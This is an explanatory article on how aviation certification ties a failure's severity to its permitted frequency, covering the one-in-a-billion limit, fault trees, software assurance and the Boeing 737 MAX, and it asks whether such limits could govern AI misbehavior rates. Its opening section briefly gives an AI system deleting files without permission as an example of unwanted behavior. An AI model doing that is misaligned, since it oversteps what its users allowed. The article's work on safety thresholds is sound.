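# Aviation's severity-dependent failure limits and whether they can be applied to AI behavior

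## How does aviation tie a failure's severity to its allowed frequency, and why one in a billion?

In aircraft certification, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. A fault that gives an airliner's crew slightly more work may occur about once in a thousand flight hours. A fault that could kill several people must be so rare that nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. Regulators translate this as at most once per billion flight hours.

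The scheme interests people who set limits for artificial intelligence because AI systems also do unwanted things at some frequency. A system's misbehavior rate is the share of uses in which it does a specified unwanted thing, such as deleting files without permission, or the number of times it does so per unit of use. The rate reflects the system's propensities, or what it tends to do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes from its capabilities, or what it can do. Developers have written limits on capabilities. For example, one Anthropic threshold, quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), concerns the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. A propensity-based red line would instead require a system's development or use to stop or change once its observed or estimated tendency to misbehave passed a set level.

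### Five grades of harm

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets out the scheme for large airplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B. The scheme grades failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or people. Many different broken parts can produce the same failure condition. For example, the FAA observes that although the software that predicts windshear (an abrupt change in the wind) may be complicated, anything that goes wrong with it results in false alerts, misleading information or the loss of the predictions.

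Each failure condition falls into one of five severity classes, and every class except the lowest has a frequency limit. In the table, 10⁻³ means one in a thousand and 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion.

| Severity class | What the failure condition does | Frequency term | Limit, as average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Leaves safety and crew workload as they were; may inconvenience passengers | No requirement | None |
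| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds slightly to crew workload; some physical discomfort for passengers | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to crew workload; physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins, or leaves the crew too overworked or distressed to fly reliably; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
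| Catastrophic | Kills more than one person, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

Each limit is the top of a band. The band for remote conditions, for instance, runs from on the order of 10⁻⁵ down to on the order of 10⁻⁷, and a calculated probability below the band also complies. The FAA asks for no calculation for minor conditions because it regards current airplanes as meeting that standard through ordinary industry practice.

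Much of the table concerns how much ability the airplane and its crew have left to deal with the next problem, so a failure condition can be classed as major, or even hazardous, on a flight that ends with everyone unhurt. In the top class, a failure that would kill two people has the same limit as one that would kill four hundred, because the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities".

The allowed frequency falls a hundredfold with each severity class from minor to catastrophic, a millionfold in all. This even spacing looks more like a convention than a finding. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, describes the reasoning as proportionality: regulators set an objective for the worst outcome, knew that some failures had no consequence, and needed grades in between. The FAA's historical appendix gives arithmetic only for the catastrophic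 limit.

The FAA defines the frequency terms in words as well as numbers. A probable condition is expected to occur at least once in the life of each airplane. A remote condition is not expected on any given airplane, but may occur several times across a number of airplanes of the type. In the life of the whole fleet, an extremely remote condition may occur a few times, and an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all.

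To see how the words and numbers fit together, suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition at the minor limit would occur about 60 times on each airplane. At the major limit, it would occur about 600 times across the fleet, which is more than the word "several" suggests. At the hazardous limit, it would occur about six times across the fleet. At the catastrophic limit, the expected number is 0.06, or roughly a one in seventeen chance that it ever occurs.

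The FAA allows some leeway in the phrase "on the order of" because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates. It may accept a result up to twice the limit for a remote condition and up to three times the limit for an extremely remote or extremely improbable one. A calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can therefore meet the one-in-a-billion limit, and at these very low values the agency may allow a larger factor case by case.

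### What "per flight hour" averages over

Every number in the table is an average probability per flight hour, which the FAA defines as a quotient:

average probability per flight hour = predicted occurrences over the operating life of all airplanes of the type ÷ total hours that those airplanes will fly

Analysts cannot count occurrences over an operating life in advance, so they normally calculate the probability that the condition arises during a typical flight of average length and divide it by the length of the flight in hours. For example, a condition with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ on a typical four-hour flight has an average probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

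The scheme expresses failure frequency per flight hour. Accident statistics also come per flight or per departure, but Vincent prefers hours, arguing that time of exposure to a risk relates best to people's lives. If a failure matters only during landing, however, averaging its probability over an eight-hour flight makes it look eight times rarer than it is at landing. To correct for this, the FAA has the manufacturer calculate the probability of such a failure per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length.

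A calculation based on the average flight can also miss dangers on longer ones, such as a slow fluid leak that may be harmless on a flight of average length but critical on a longer one. The FAA wants a better model of the average risk when the simple calculation would differ much from the rate predicted over the fleet's whole life. Manufacturers also usually may not assume good weather to lower the estimated risk. If an airplane is built to land in very low visibility, the analysis should normally treat low visibility as certain. Even with these corrections, the figure is an average over a fleet, and a particular flight may carry more or less risk.

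### Binding words and advisory numbers

The probabilities in the table are not law. The binding rule is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended on 27 August 2024. It requires manufacturers to design the airplane's systems so that every catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, every hazardous one extremely remote and every major one remote. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The regulations define these terms in words. The powers of ten are in the circular, which the FAA says lacks the force of law and describes one acceptable way of showing compliance, so a manufacturer may propose another.

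The corresponding rule for small airplanes, *14 C.F.R. § 23.2510*, also gives no numbers. It requires "a logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between a failure's average probability and its severity, and it uses the same three pairings of severity class and frequency term.

The regulator can accept a thorough argument based on engineering judgment for a simple, familiar system, and it can reject a design that meets the numerical guidelines. The FAA says that meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

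### Where one in a billion comes from

According to the historical appendix of the FAA's circular, the catastrophic limit began with a calculation that the British Civil Aviation Authority made in the 1960s, while working on the design and certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde. The authority put the probability of a severe accident from any cause at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. Severe accidents of that kind should therefore happen less than once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

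That was a limit on all catastrophic failure conditions taken together, and it was awkward to use. To check it, someone would have had to analyze every such hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, a task that the British authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

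limit per condition = (accident rate × share due to systems) ÷ number of catastrophic conditions = (10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The three inputs differ considerably in quality. The accident rate rests on experience and the one-tenth share is a rough estimate, but the hundred conditions are, in the FAA's word, "theoretical". The limit for each condition is inversely proportional to the number assumed, so assuming ten times as many would make it ten times stricter. If the limit stays at 10⁻⁹ but the true number is different, the total risk changes in proportion to that number.

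| Catastrophic conditions on the aircraft | Limit for each that keeps the total at 10⁻⁷ | Total if each sits at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

The totals in the last column add the probabilities of the conditions as if they were separate, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are this low. If a thousand conditions were each exactly at the limit, systems alone would cause as many severe accidents as the British authority had attributed to all causes combined.

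The conditions are hard to count because their number depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Vincent notes that few conditions at the level of the whole aircraft can lead to a catastrophe. His examples are an unrecoverable loss of control and, for a flight on instruments, the loss of all displayed cockpit information. An analyst who splits one of these into ten narrower conditions and allows each the full 10⁻⁹ has allowed ten times the risk for the same aircraft.

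Vincent also gives a version that starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million, but because the objective was supposed to improve on the record, the limit for all systems became one per ten million. Dividing by a hundred then gives 10⁻⁹, as before. Without the improvement, the result would have been 4 × 10⁻⁹. The two accounts reach the same number from accident rates that differ by a factor of four. Neither supports reading the limit as more exact than a power of ten, and an input that was wrong by a factor of two or three would probably have left it unchanged.

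### From Concorde to the 2024 circular

Authorities began using probability in aircraft certification because older methods had stopped working. Early airworthiness codes prescribed details such as how to guard chain sprockets. Vincent describes aircraft before the 1950s as collections of fairly simple, self-contained systems, where one failure rarely affected anything else. Electrical power was the exception, because several systems needed for safe flight depended on it. In the early 1960s, automatic landing equipment had so many connections and dependencies that its safety was no longer obvious from inspection. Authorities responded by specifying an expected level of safety and leaving designers to show, through analysis and tests, that they had reached it.

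Concorde had even more complex systems, and its standard took this approach further. The standard graded hazards as minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and gave numbers to every grade except catastrophic. The FAA explains that the overriding principle for catastrophic conditions was that no single failure should foreseeably cause one, so the standard capped only their sum, at 10⁻⁷. The equal division among a hundred conditions produced the per-condition figure of 10⁻⁹ when the British authority extended the Concorde approach to its general code, the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. Even in that code, the figure did not apply to catastrophes that a single failure could cause.

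American regulators had been moving in the same direction. In 1970 the FAA began requiring manufacturers to consider multiple faults as well as single ones, and FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) added the agency's first numerical probabilities. The circular sorted an airplane's functions, rather than its failure conditions, into three groups. Failures of non-essential functions could be probable (10⁻⁵ per flight hour or more), failures of essential functions had to be improbable (10⁻⁵ or less), and failures of critical functions, which the airplane needed to continue safe flight and landing, had to be extremely improbable (10⁻⁹ or less). The FAA called these ranges "goals" and considered them to overlap because probability estimates are inexact.

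The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) replaced the three groups of functions with three classes of failure condition: minor, major and catastrophic. The major class covered everything from a significant increase in the crew's workload to a crew that could no longer be trusted to do its job, and its allowed probabilities ran from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. The FAA acknowledged this breadth by telling manufacturers to agree early with the certifying office on an acceptable probability for each major condition, lower for the more severe ones. European authorities had kept the British "hazardous" class. When they first issued their code for large airplanes in October 2003, they adopted the changes that a joint working group had recommended, according to the excerpt of the American rule in NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.901-1* entry. The FAA added the hazardous class to its own rule only in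 August 2024, and the two sides' severity classes and probability terms now match.

The one-in-a-billion figure stayed the same through all these revisions. The FAA's justification is that airplanes designed under this combination of fail-safe design, qualitative guidance and numerical limits have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the combination but weaker evidence for the number, because we can't tell from it whether a limit of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), with the same engineering practice, would have been any less safe.

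### Looser limits for small aircraft

For small aircraft, the limit often differs from one in a billion, by as much as a factor of a thousand. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (AC 23.1309-1E, 2011), which the agency lists as active, divides small airplanes into four certification classes and gives each its own set of limits.

| Severity class | Class I: typically one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | Class II: typically several piston engines, or turbines, up to 6,000 lb | Class III: typically above 6,000 lb | Class IV: typically commuter airplanes |
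|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA calculated the figure for the smallest class with the Concorde method but used different inputs. Historically, single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per ten thousand flight hours in restricted visibility from operational and airframe-related causes. About a tenth of the accidents in the databases came from the airplane's systems, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The agency divided this by ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, where the British had assumed a hundred, to get a limit of 10⁻⁶ for each. The shorter list of conditions accounts for a factor of ten in the thousandfold difference from an airliner's limit, and a worse safety record accounts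 for the remaining factor of a hundred.

The limit for new light airplanes is looser partly because light airplanes have crashed more often. The FAA says that heavier airplanes have a lower fatal accident rate and "therefore" a lower permitted probability of failure. Past accident rates and the simplicity of a light airplane's systems are facts, but basing the limit for new designs on the accident rates people have tolerated is a decision that engineering doesn't require.

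The number of people on board explains part of the difference. Lectromec, a company that writes on aircraft wiring and certification, gives this as the reason, since a catastrophic failure in a larger aircraft can kill many more people. But the limits don't consistently follow the number of seats. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2021), an industry standard since superseded or withdrawn in that edition, has the same four sets of limits. It puts a six-passenger airplane with one piston engine under the 10⁻⁶ limit, but one with the same number of passengers and a single turbine engine under the 10⁻⁷ limit.

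ASTM defends engine type as an acceptable proxy for factors such as low-speed performance, system complexity and the pilot's expected workload. The rule's history explains the choice better. When regulators replaced the old weight-and-engine classes with levels based on seating, some small airplanes would have faced a stricter standard. The standards committee introduced its table to prevent that and to stay consistent with the FAA's existing numbers.

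Some small aircraft may also be held to the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹. Vincent reported in 2021 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to apply it to the electric air taxis now in development when they carry passengers over congested areas. The agency apparently considered who would be exposed, and where, as well as the aircraft's size.

The binding rule for small airplanes requires catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable" in every class of airplane. For commuter airplanes, the FAA takes this in its full sense, which is that the condition is never expected in the life of the fleet. For other classes, it notes that the likelihood "may be greater". The same phrase can therefore mean one in a million or one in a billion, depending on the class of airplane.

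### Conditions on the use of the numbers

The FAA allows the figures to be used only to evaluate "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. The circular's list of definitions doesn't include that phrase, but it most naturally means a contributor whose frequency engineers can estimate from data and reduce by design, such as a pump or a sensor with a long record of failures in service.

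The FAA also insists that the figures are neither goals nor expectations for the accident rate, although the derivation in the same appendix starts from an accident rate. The calculation leaves out causes that no one could assign a probability to. An airplane can meet every limit and still crash from one of these causes, so the sum of the calculated probabilities is not a forecast of accidents.

If relevant experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can occur, the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient proof that the condition is extremely improbable. For example, if an analysis puts a failure at one in ten billion hours but the failure has already happened on a similar airplane, the analysis is probably wrong.

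The numerical limits do not cover several important causes of accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors. In 1988 it stated that its methods did not directly apply to software either, because nobody could assess the number or kinds of errors left after development and testing, and it referred manufacturers to a separate standard for writing and checking code. Emergency exits and emergency lighting are exempt from the severity-and-frequency rule because evacuations arise in too many ways for anyone to determine the probability. For this equipment, the FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The external events that a manufacturer must consider do not include sabotage or other intentional acts.

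## How does a manufacturer show that a failure is rare enough?

Manufacturers calculate the rate of catastrophic failures because one failure per billion flight hours is too rare to measure before an airplane enters service. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and the example fleet of 1,000 airplanes would log only 60 million hours in its whole life. Manufacturers start with the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure, and work out how often those parts would fail in a combination that causes a catastrophe. For example, a part that fails once per million hours would fail about three times a year in a fleet that flies three million hours a year, so several years of service records give a usable estimate.

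Multiplying two such rates gives a very small number, but the result is valid only if the parts fail independently. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that they do, as well as supply the rates.

### From hazards to a fault tree

The first step is a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the airplane and each of its systems do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. For wheel brakes, they might consider no braking, braking on one side only, and braking that nobody commanded. The FAA wants this done early in the design, before anyone analyzes particular hardware. It also wants engineers to consider functions failing together, because conditions that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

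Engineers then give each failure condition a severity class. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative". Engineers judge what would make the effect worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and what would make it milder, such as the crew noticing the problem and responding in time.

The severity class determines both the frequency limit and how closely the manufacturer must examine the design. For a major condition in a familiar type of system, a design review and a good service record are usually enough. A hazardous or catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed quantitative analysis.

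That analysis is often a fault tree. The engineer puts the failure condition at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the probabilities when any one event is enough, as long as they are small. The lowest level of the tree contains the failures of single parts, with rates taken from the service history of the same or similar parts where it exists. The FAA asks for the steady failure rate of a mature part, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in.

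A second method, failure modes and effects analysis, works in the opposite direction, from the ways each part can fail up to the effects of those failures. It can therefore supply the events at the bottom of the tree.

### Multiplying two failures

The FAA gives a simple example in which a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden. A backup pump that has stopped working is a failure of this kind if nothing alerts the crew, because the airplane flies normally until the main pump fails too. Suppose the probability that the hidden failure is already present is 1/1000, and the second failure occurs at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The catastrophe then occurs at

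10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

which just meets the limit. If the second part failed ten times as often, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of the hidden failure could be no more than 10⁻⁴.

The figure of 1/1000 depends on maintenance. The probability that a part has a hidden failure is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks. If a part fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is checked every 1,000 hours, the probability that it is broken by the end of that period is 4/1000. Checking it every 250 hours would lower this to 1/1000. An inspection schedule can therefore be part of the proof of safety, and some of these checks become mandatory conditions of the airplane's certificate.

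A low total probability is not always enough. In the FAA's longer example, seven combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophe on a flight of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is under the limit, but three of the combinations still do not meet the FAA's requirements. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA sets two further conditions. The probability of the hidden failure must not exceed 1/1000, and once that failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

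The condition on remaining risk limits the danger to people who board an airplane that already has the hidden fault. On that airplane, one more failure would cause a catastrophe, even if the fleet's average risk is low.

### When two failures share a cause

Now suppose that a single event, such as a leak that soaks both pumps, can disable them together, and that it happens at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The engineer has to add this to the tree as a separate route to the catastrophe:

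(10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶) + 10⁻⁷ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The result is about a hundred times the limit. The shared cause accounts for 99 percent of the result, so making either pump ten times more reliable would barely change it. The table shows the result for other rates of the shared cause.

| Rate of the shared cause, per hour | Total rate of the catastrophe, per hour | Multiple of the 10⁻⁹ limit |
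|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 101 |

A shared cause that occurs at 10⁻⁹ per hour doubles the risk of losing both pumps, although it would produce only about one in a thousand of the second pump's failures. In a fleet flying three million hours a year, it would occur about once in 330 years. A manufacturer can establish from service records how often each pump fails, but cannot use them to rule out a shared cause this rare. The claim that the pumps fail independently therefore has to rest mainly on an understanding of the design.

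Manufacturers support it with common-cause analysis. The FAA warns that the independence assumed in a calculation may not exist in practice, and it divides the search for shared causes into three studies:

- Zonal safety analysis examines equipment installed close together, where one unit's malfunction or a maintenance mistake could damage its neighbors.
- Particular risk analysis considers events from outside the systems concerned, such as fires, leaking fluids, bird strikes, tire bursts and lightning.
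- Common mode analysis checks whether failures that the fault tree treats as separate could come from the same error in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance.

When engineers find a link, they can move the units apart, isolate them or give them separate power supplies. But the studies cover only the causes that somebody thinks of, and the multiplication implicitly assigns a probability of zero to the rest.

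### Single failures and crew errors

The rule against catastrophic single failures overrides any such calculation. Under the FAA's guidance, the manufacturer must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during a flight. A valve therefore cannot be the only thing preventing a crash, even if its calculated failure rate is one in ten billion hours. The FAA also treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The leak that disables both pumps would break this rule and exceed the numerical limit.

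A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude will not happen. The FAA does not let manufacturers use probabilistic methods to show that a failure qualifies.

The rule is sensible because a rate of 10⁻⁶ for one part can come from service records, but a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would be an extrapolation far beyond them. By requiring at least two independent failures, the FAA keeps the calculation closer to measured rates.

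The safety of a design often depends on what flight crews and maintenance workers do. The FAA does not ask for the probability that they will make mistakes, so it relies on a nearly yes-or-no judgment by engineers, pilots and human factors specialists. They check whether the warning will appear, whether the crew will recognize it, and whether the crew can reasonably be expected to do the right thing in time. If so, the analysis may assume the action succeeds; otherwise, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

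An analysis that assumes the crew will respond correctly can leave out a large risk. If a failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and crews mishandle it fatally one time in a hundred, fatal accidents occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, but it does not ask them to estimate how often that would happen.

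### Why software has levels instead of failure rates

Failure rates suit random failures, which come from wear, corrosion and chance damage. These failures occur at different times in identical parts, so engineers can measure their rate across a large group. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy contains the mistake and fails whenever the conditions that trigger it arise.

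Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, and a backup helps less than usual. If a program fails in circumstances that arise at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, two computers running that program on the same inputs will fail together at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Multiplying the two rates would give 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low by a factor of 100,000.

Testing cannot show that a complex system's failures are rare enough. The FAA considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. It therefore accepts what it calls development assurance, which is evidence about how carefully the developer specified, wrote and checked the system. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes assurance as the way to manage systematic errors. According to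 the paper, an aircraft function has two separate sets of safety requirements, one for its failure rate and one for its development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E.

For software, the FAA recognizes the standard DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards organization. Each piece of software has a level based on how severe a failure it could cause, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Typical objectives are that every requirement has tests and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

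| Level | Worst failure condition the software could cause | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for B, plus every condition that can by itself change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement, and every decision with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

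Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but someone independent must verify 30 objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B. Level D mostly concerns whether the software meets its high-level requirements, with much less scrutiny of the code itself.

DO-178C relies on the judgment that more rigorous development leaves fewer serious errors. It provides no way to convert a software level into a probability, and meeting all 71 objectives does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. The checks mostly compare software with its requirements, so code that meets them can still do something dangerous if the requirements are wrong. The FAA therefore also expects manufacturers to validate the requirements for the whole system.

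Designers can reduce the burden by applying the most rigorous development process to the simplest part of a system, where it is easiest to carry out. Fenn and colleagues describe a simple monitor, developed to level A, that checks the output of a complex function developed to level C and disconnects the function when the output is invalid. This makes sense only if losing the function is less dangerous than letting it malfunction.

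### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, exposed a weakness in the first step of this process, where engineers choose the severity class. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail.

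In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. The agency reported that in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer if the reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

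Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in normal flight, largely because of how it expected pilots to respond. It assumed that they would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement, counter it with ordinary control inputs, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

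The analysis also relied on pilots responding quickly. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the analysis allowed four seconds for a correct response, one to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree in that time, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on these times. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

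Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and it triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these distractions, so the tests were weak evidence of how a crew would respond to the real failure.

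MCAS also changed during development, when Boeing extended it from high speeds to low speeds as well. The NTSB reports that after a revision in March 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept it in the same severity class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed, or adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design.

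The panel also questioned some of the arithmetic. Boeing had classed another MCAS failure condition as hazardous, which requires a probability of 10⁻⁷ or less. To meet this limit, the analysis multiplied the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed probability that the airplane would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, so the probability of the system failure itself could be as high as 10⁻⁴. The panel thought the FAA had meant the 10⁻³ figure for choosing which flight tests to run.

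#### What happened in flight

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these movements but did not fully correct the last few, and the airplane crashed with 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew apparently switched off the electric trim, as the runaway stabilizer procedure required, but the airplane remained out of trim with its nose pulling down. They apparently switched the trim back on, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the airplane crashed with 157 people on board.

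In both cases, MCAS acted as Boeing had designed it to, but on a false reading. Every airplane of the type was designed so that one faulty sensor could start the sequence. The FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the airplane listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

The Lion Air airplane's previous flight provides some evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could handle the failure. A different crew faced the same false reading and flew on to a safe landing. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and then switched it off again when the problem returned. But the NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions, although it cautioned that it was not analyzing the actions of the accident pilots.

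#### The cost of the wrong class

Boeing classed wrong activation of MCAS as major, which allowed a rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10⁻⁹, ten thousand times stricter. More importantly, the rule against catastrophic single failures would have prohibited a design in which one bad sensor could cause wrong activation, however reliable the sensor was. Better failure data would not have corrected the mistake, because engineers would have compared the data with the wrong limit.

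The difference between the major and catastrophic limits is large over the life of a fleet. If 4,800 airplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a condition at the major limit will occur about 2,900 times. Even if pilots recover 99.5 percent of the time, about 14 of those occurrences will end in a crash. A condition at the catastrophic limit is expected to occur about 0.3 times.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued a directive on 7 November 2018 that expanded the instructions to pilots on handling a runaway stabilizer. According to FlightGlobal, it completed its own risk assessment on 3 December. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports the estimate as 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 airplanes, if nobody made improvements. At 60,000 hours per airplane, this is roughly 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, about fifty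 times the catastrophic limit.

The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It prohibited flights in the United States only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the airplane, asked why the FAA had not grounded it once the analysis was complete. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that an expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the risk assessment process, and that the FAA declined to discuss the MAX assessment with the panel.

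Boeing's revised software compares the readings of the two sensors. Dan Elwell, the FAA's deputy administrator, testified that MCAS cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can otherwise operate only once until the problem is completely resolved (Air101, 2019). A single false reading now disables MCAS, a failure Boeing had classed as minor, instead of causing repeated nose-down movements.

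Regulators have been slower to settle how to account for pilots' responses. In 2019 the NTSB urged the FAA to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how crews respond to failures, and thought researchers probably already had more rigorous methods than certification required. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of pilot response times. The FAA followed that instruction in its 2024 circular, where it still describes quantitative assessments of crew errors as infeasible.

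## How does a risk matrix express the same rule?

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood categories on one axis, severity categories on the other, and a rating in each cell. The aviation table becomes a risk matrix when the severity classes go across the top and the frequency terms go down the side. In each column, every frequency up to that class's limit is rated acceptable, and every higher frequency is rated unacceptable. The FAA includes this grid in its 2024 circular.

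| | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Remote | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Extremely remote | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Extremely improbable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The boundary between the two ratings drops one row with each column. The grid contains the same limits as the table but leaves out the rule against single failures. The FAA can therefore still reject a design that falls in an acceptable cell.

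### The US military's matrix

Many matrices have more than two ratings. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) applies to military hardware, software and infrastructure. It has four severity categories, defined by injury, environmental damage or financial loss. The table below gives its ratings but omits the environmental criteria and shortens the injury criteria.

| Probability level, with example numbers | Catastrophic: a death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1–10 million | Marginal: an injury that costs a work day, or $100,000–$1 million | Negligible: a lesser injury, or under $100,000 |
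|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers cannot move a hazard to this level by adding warnings, training or protective equipment.

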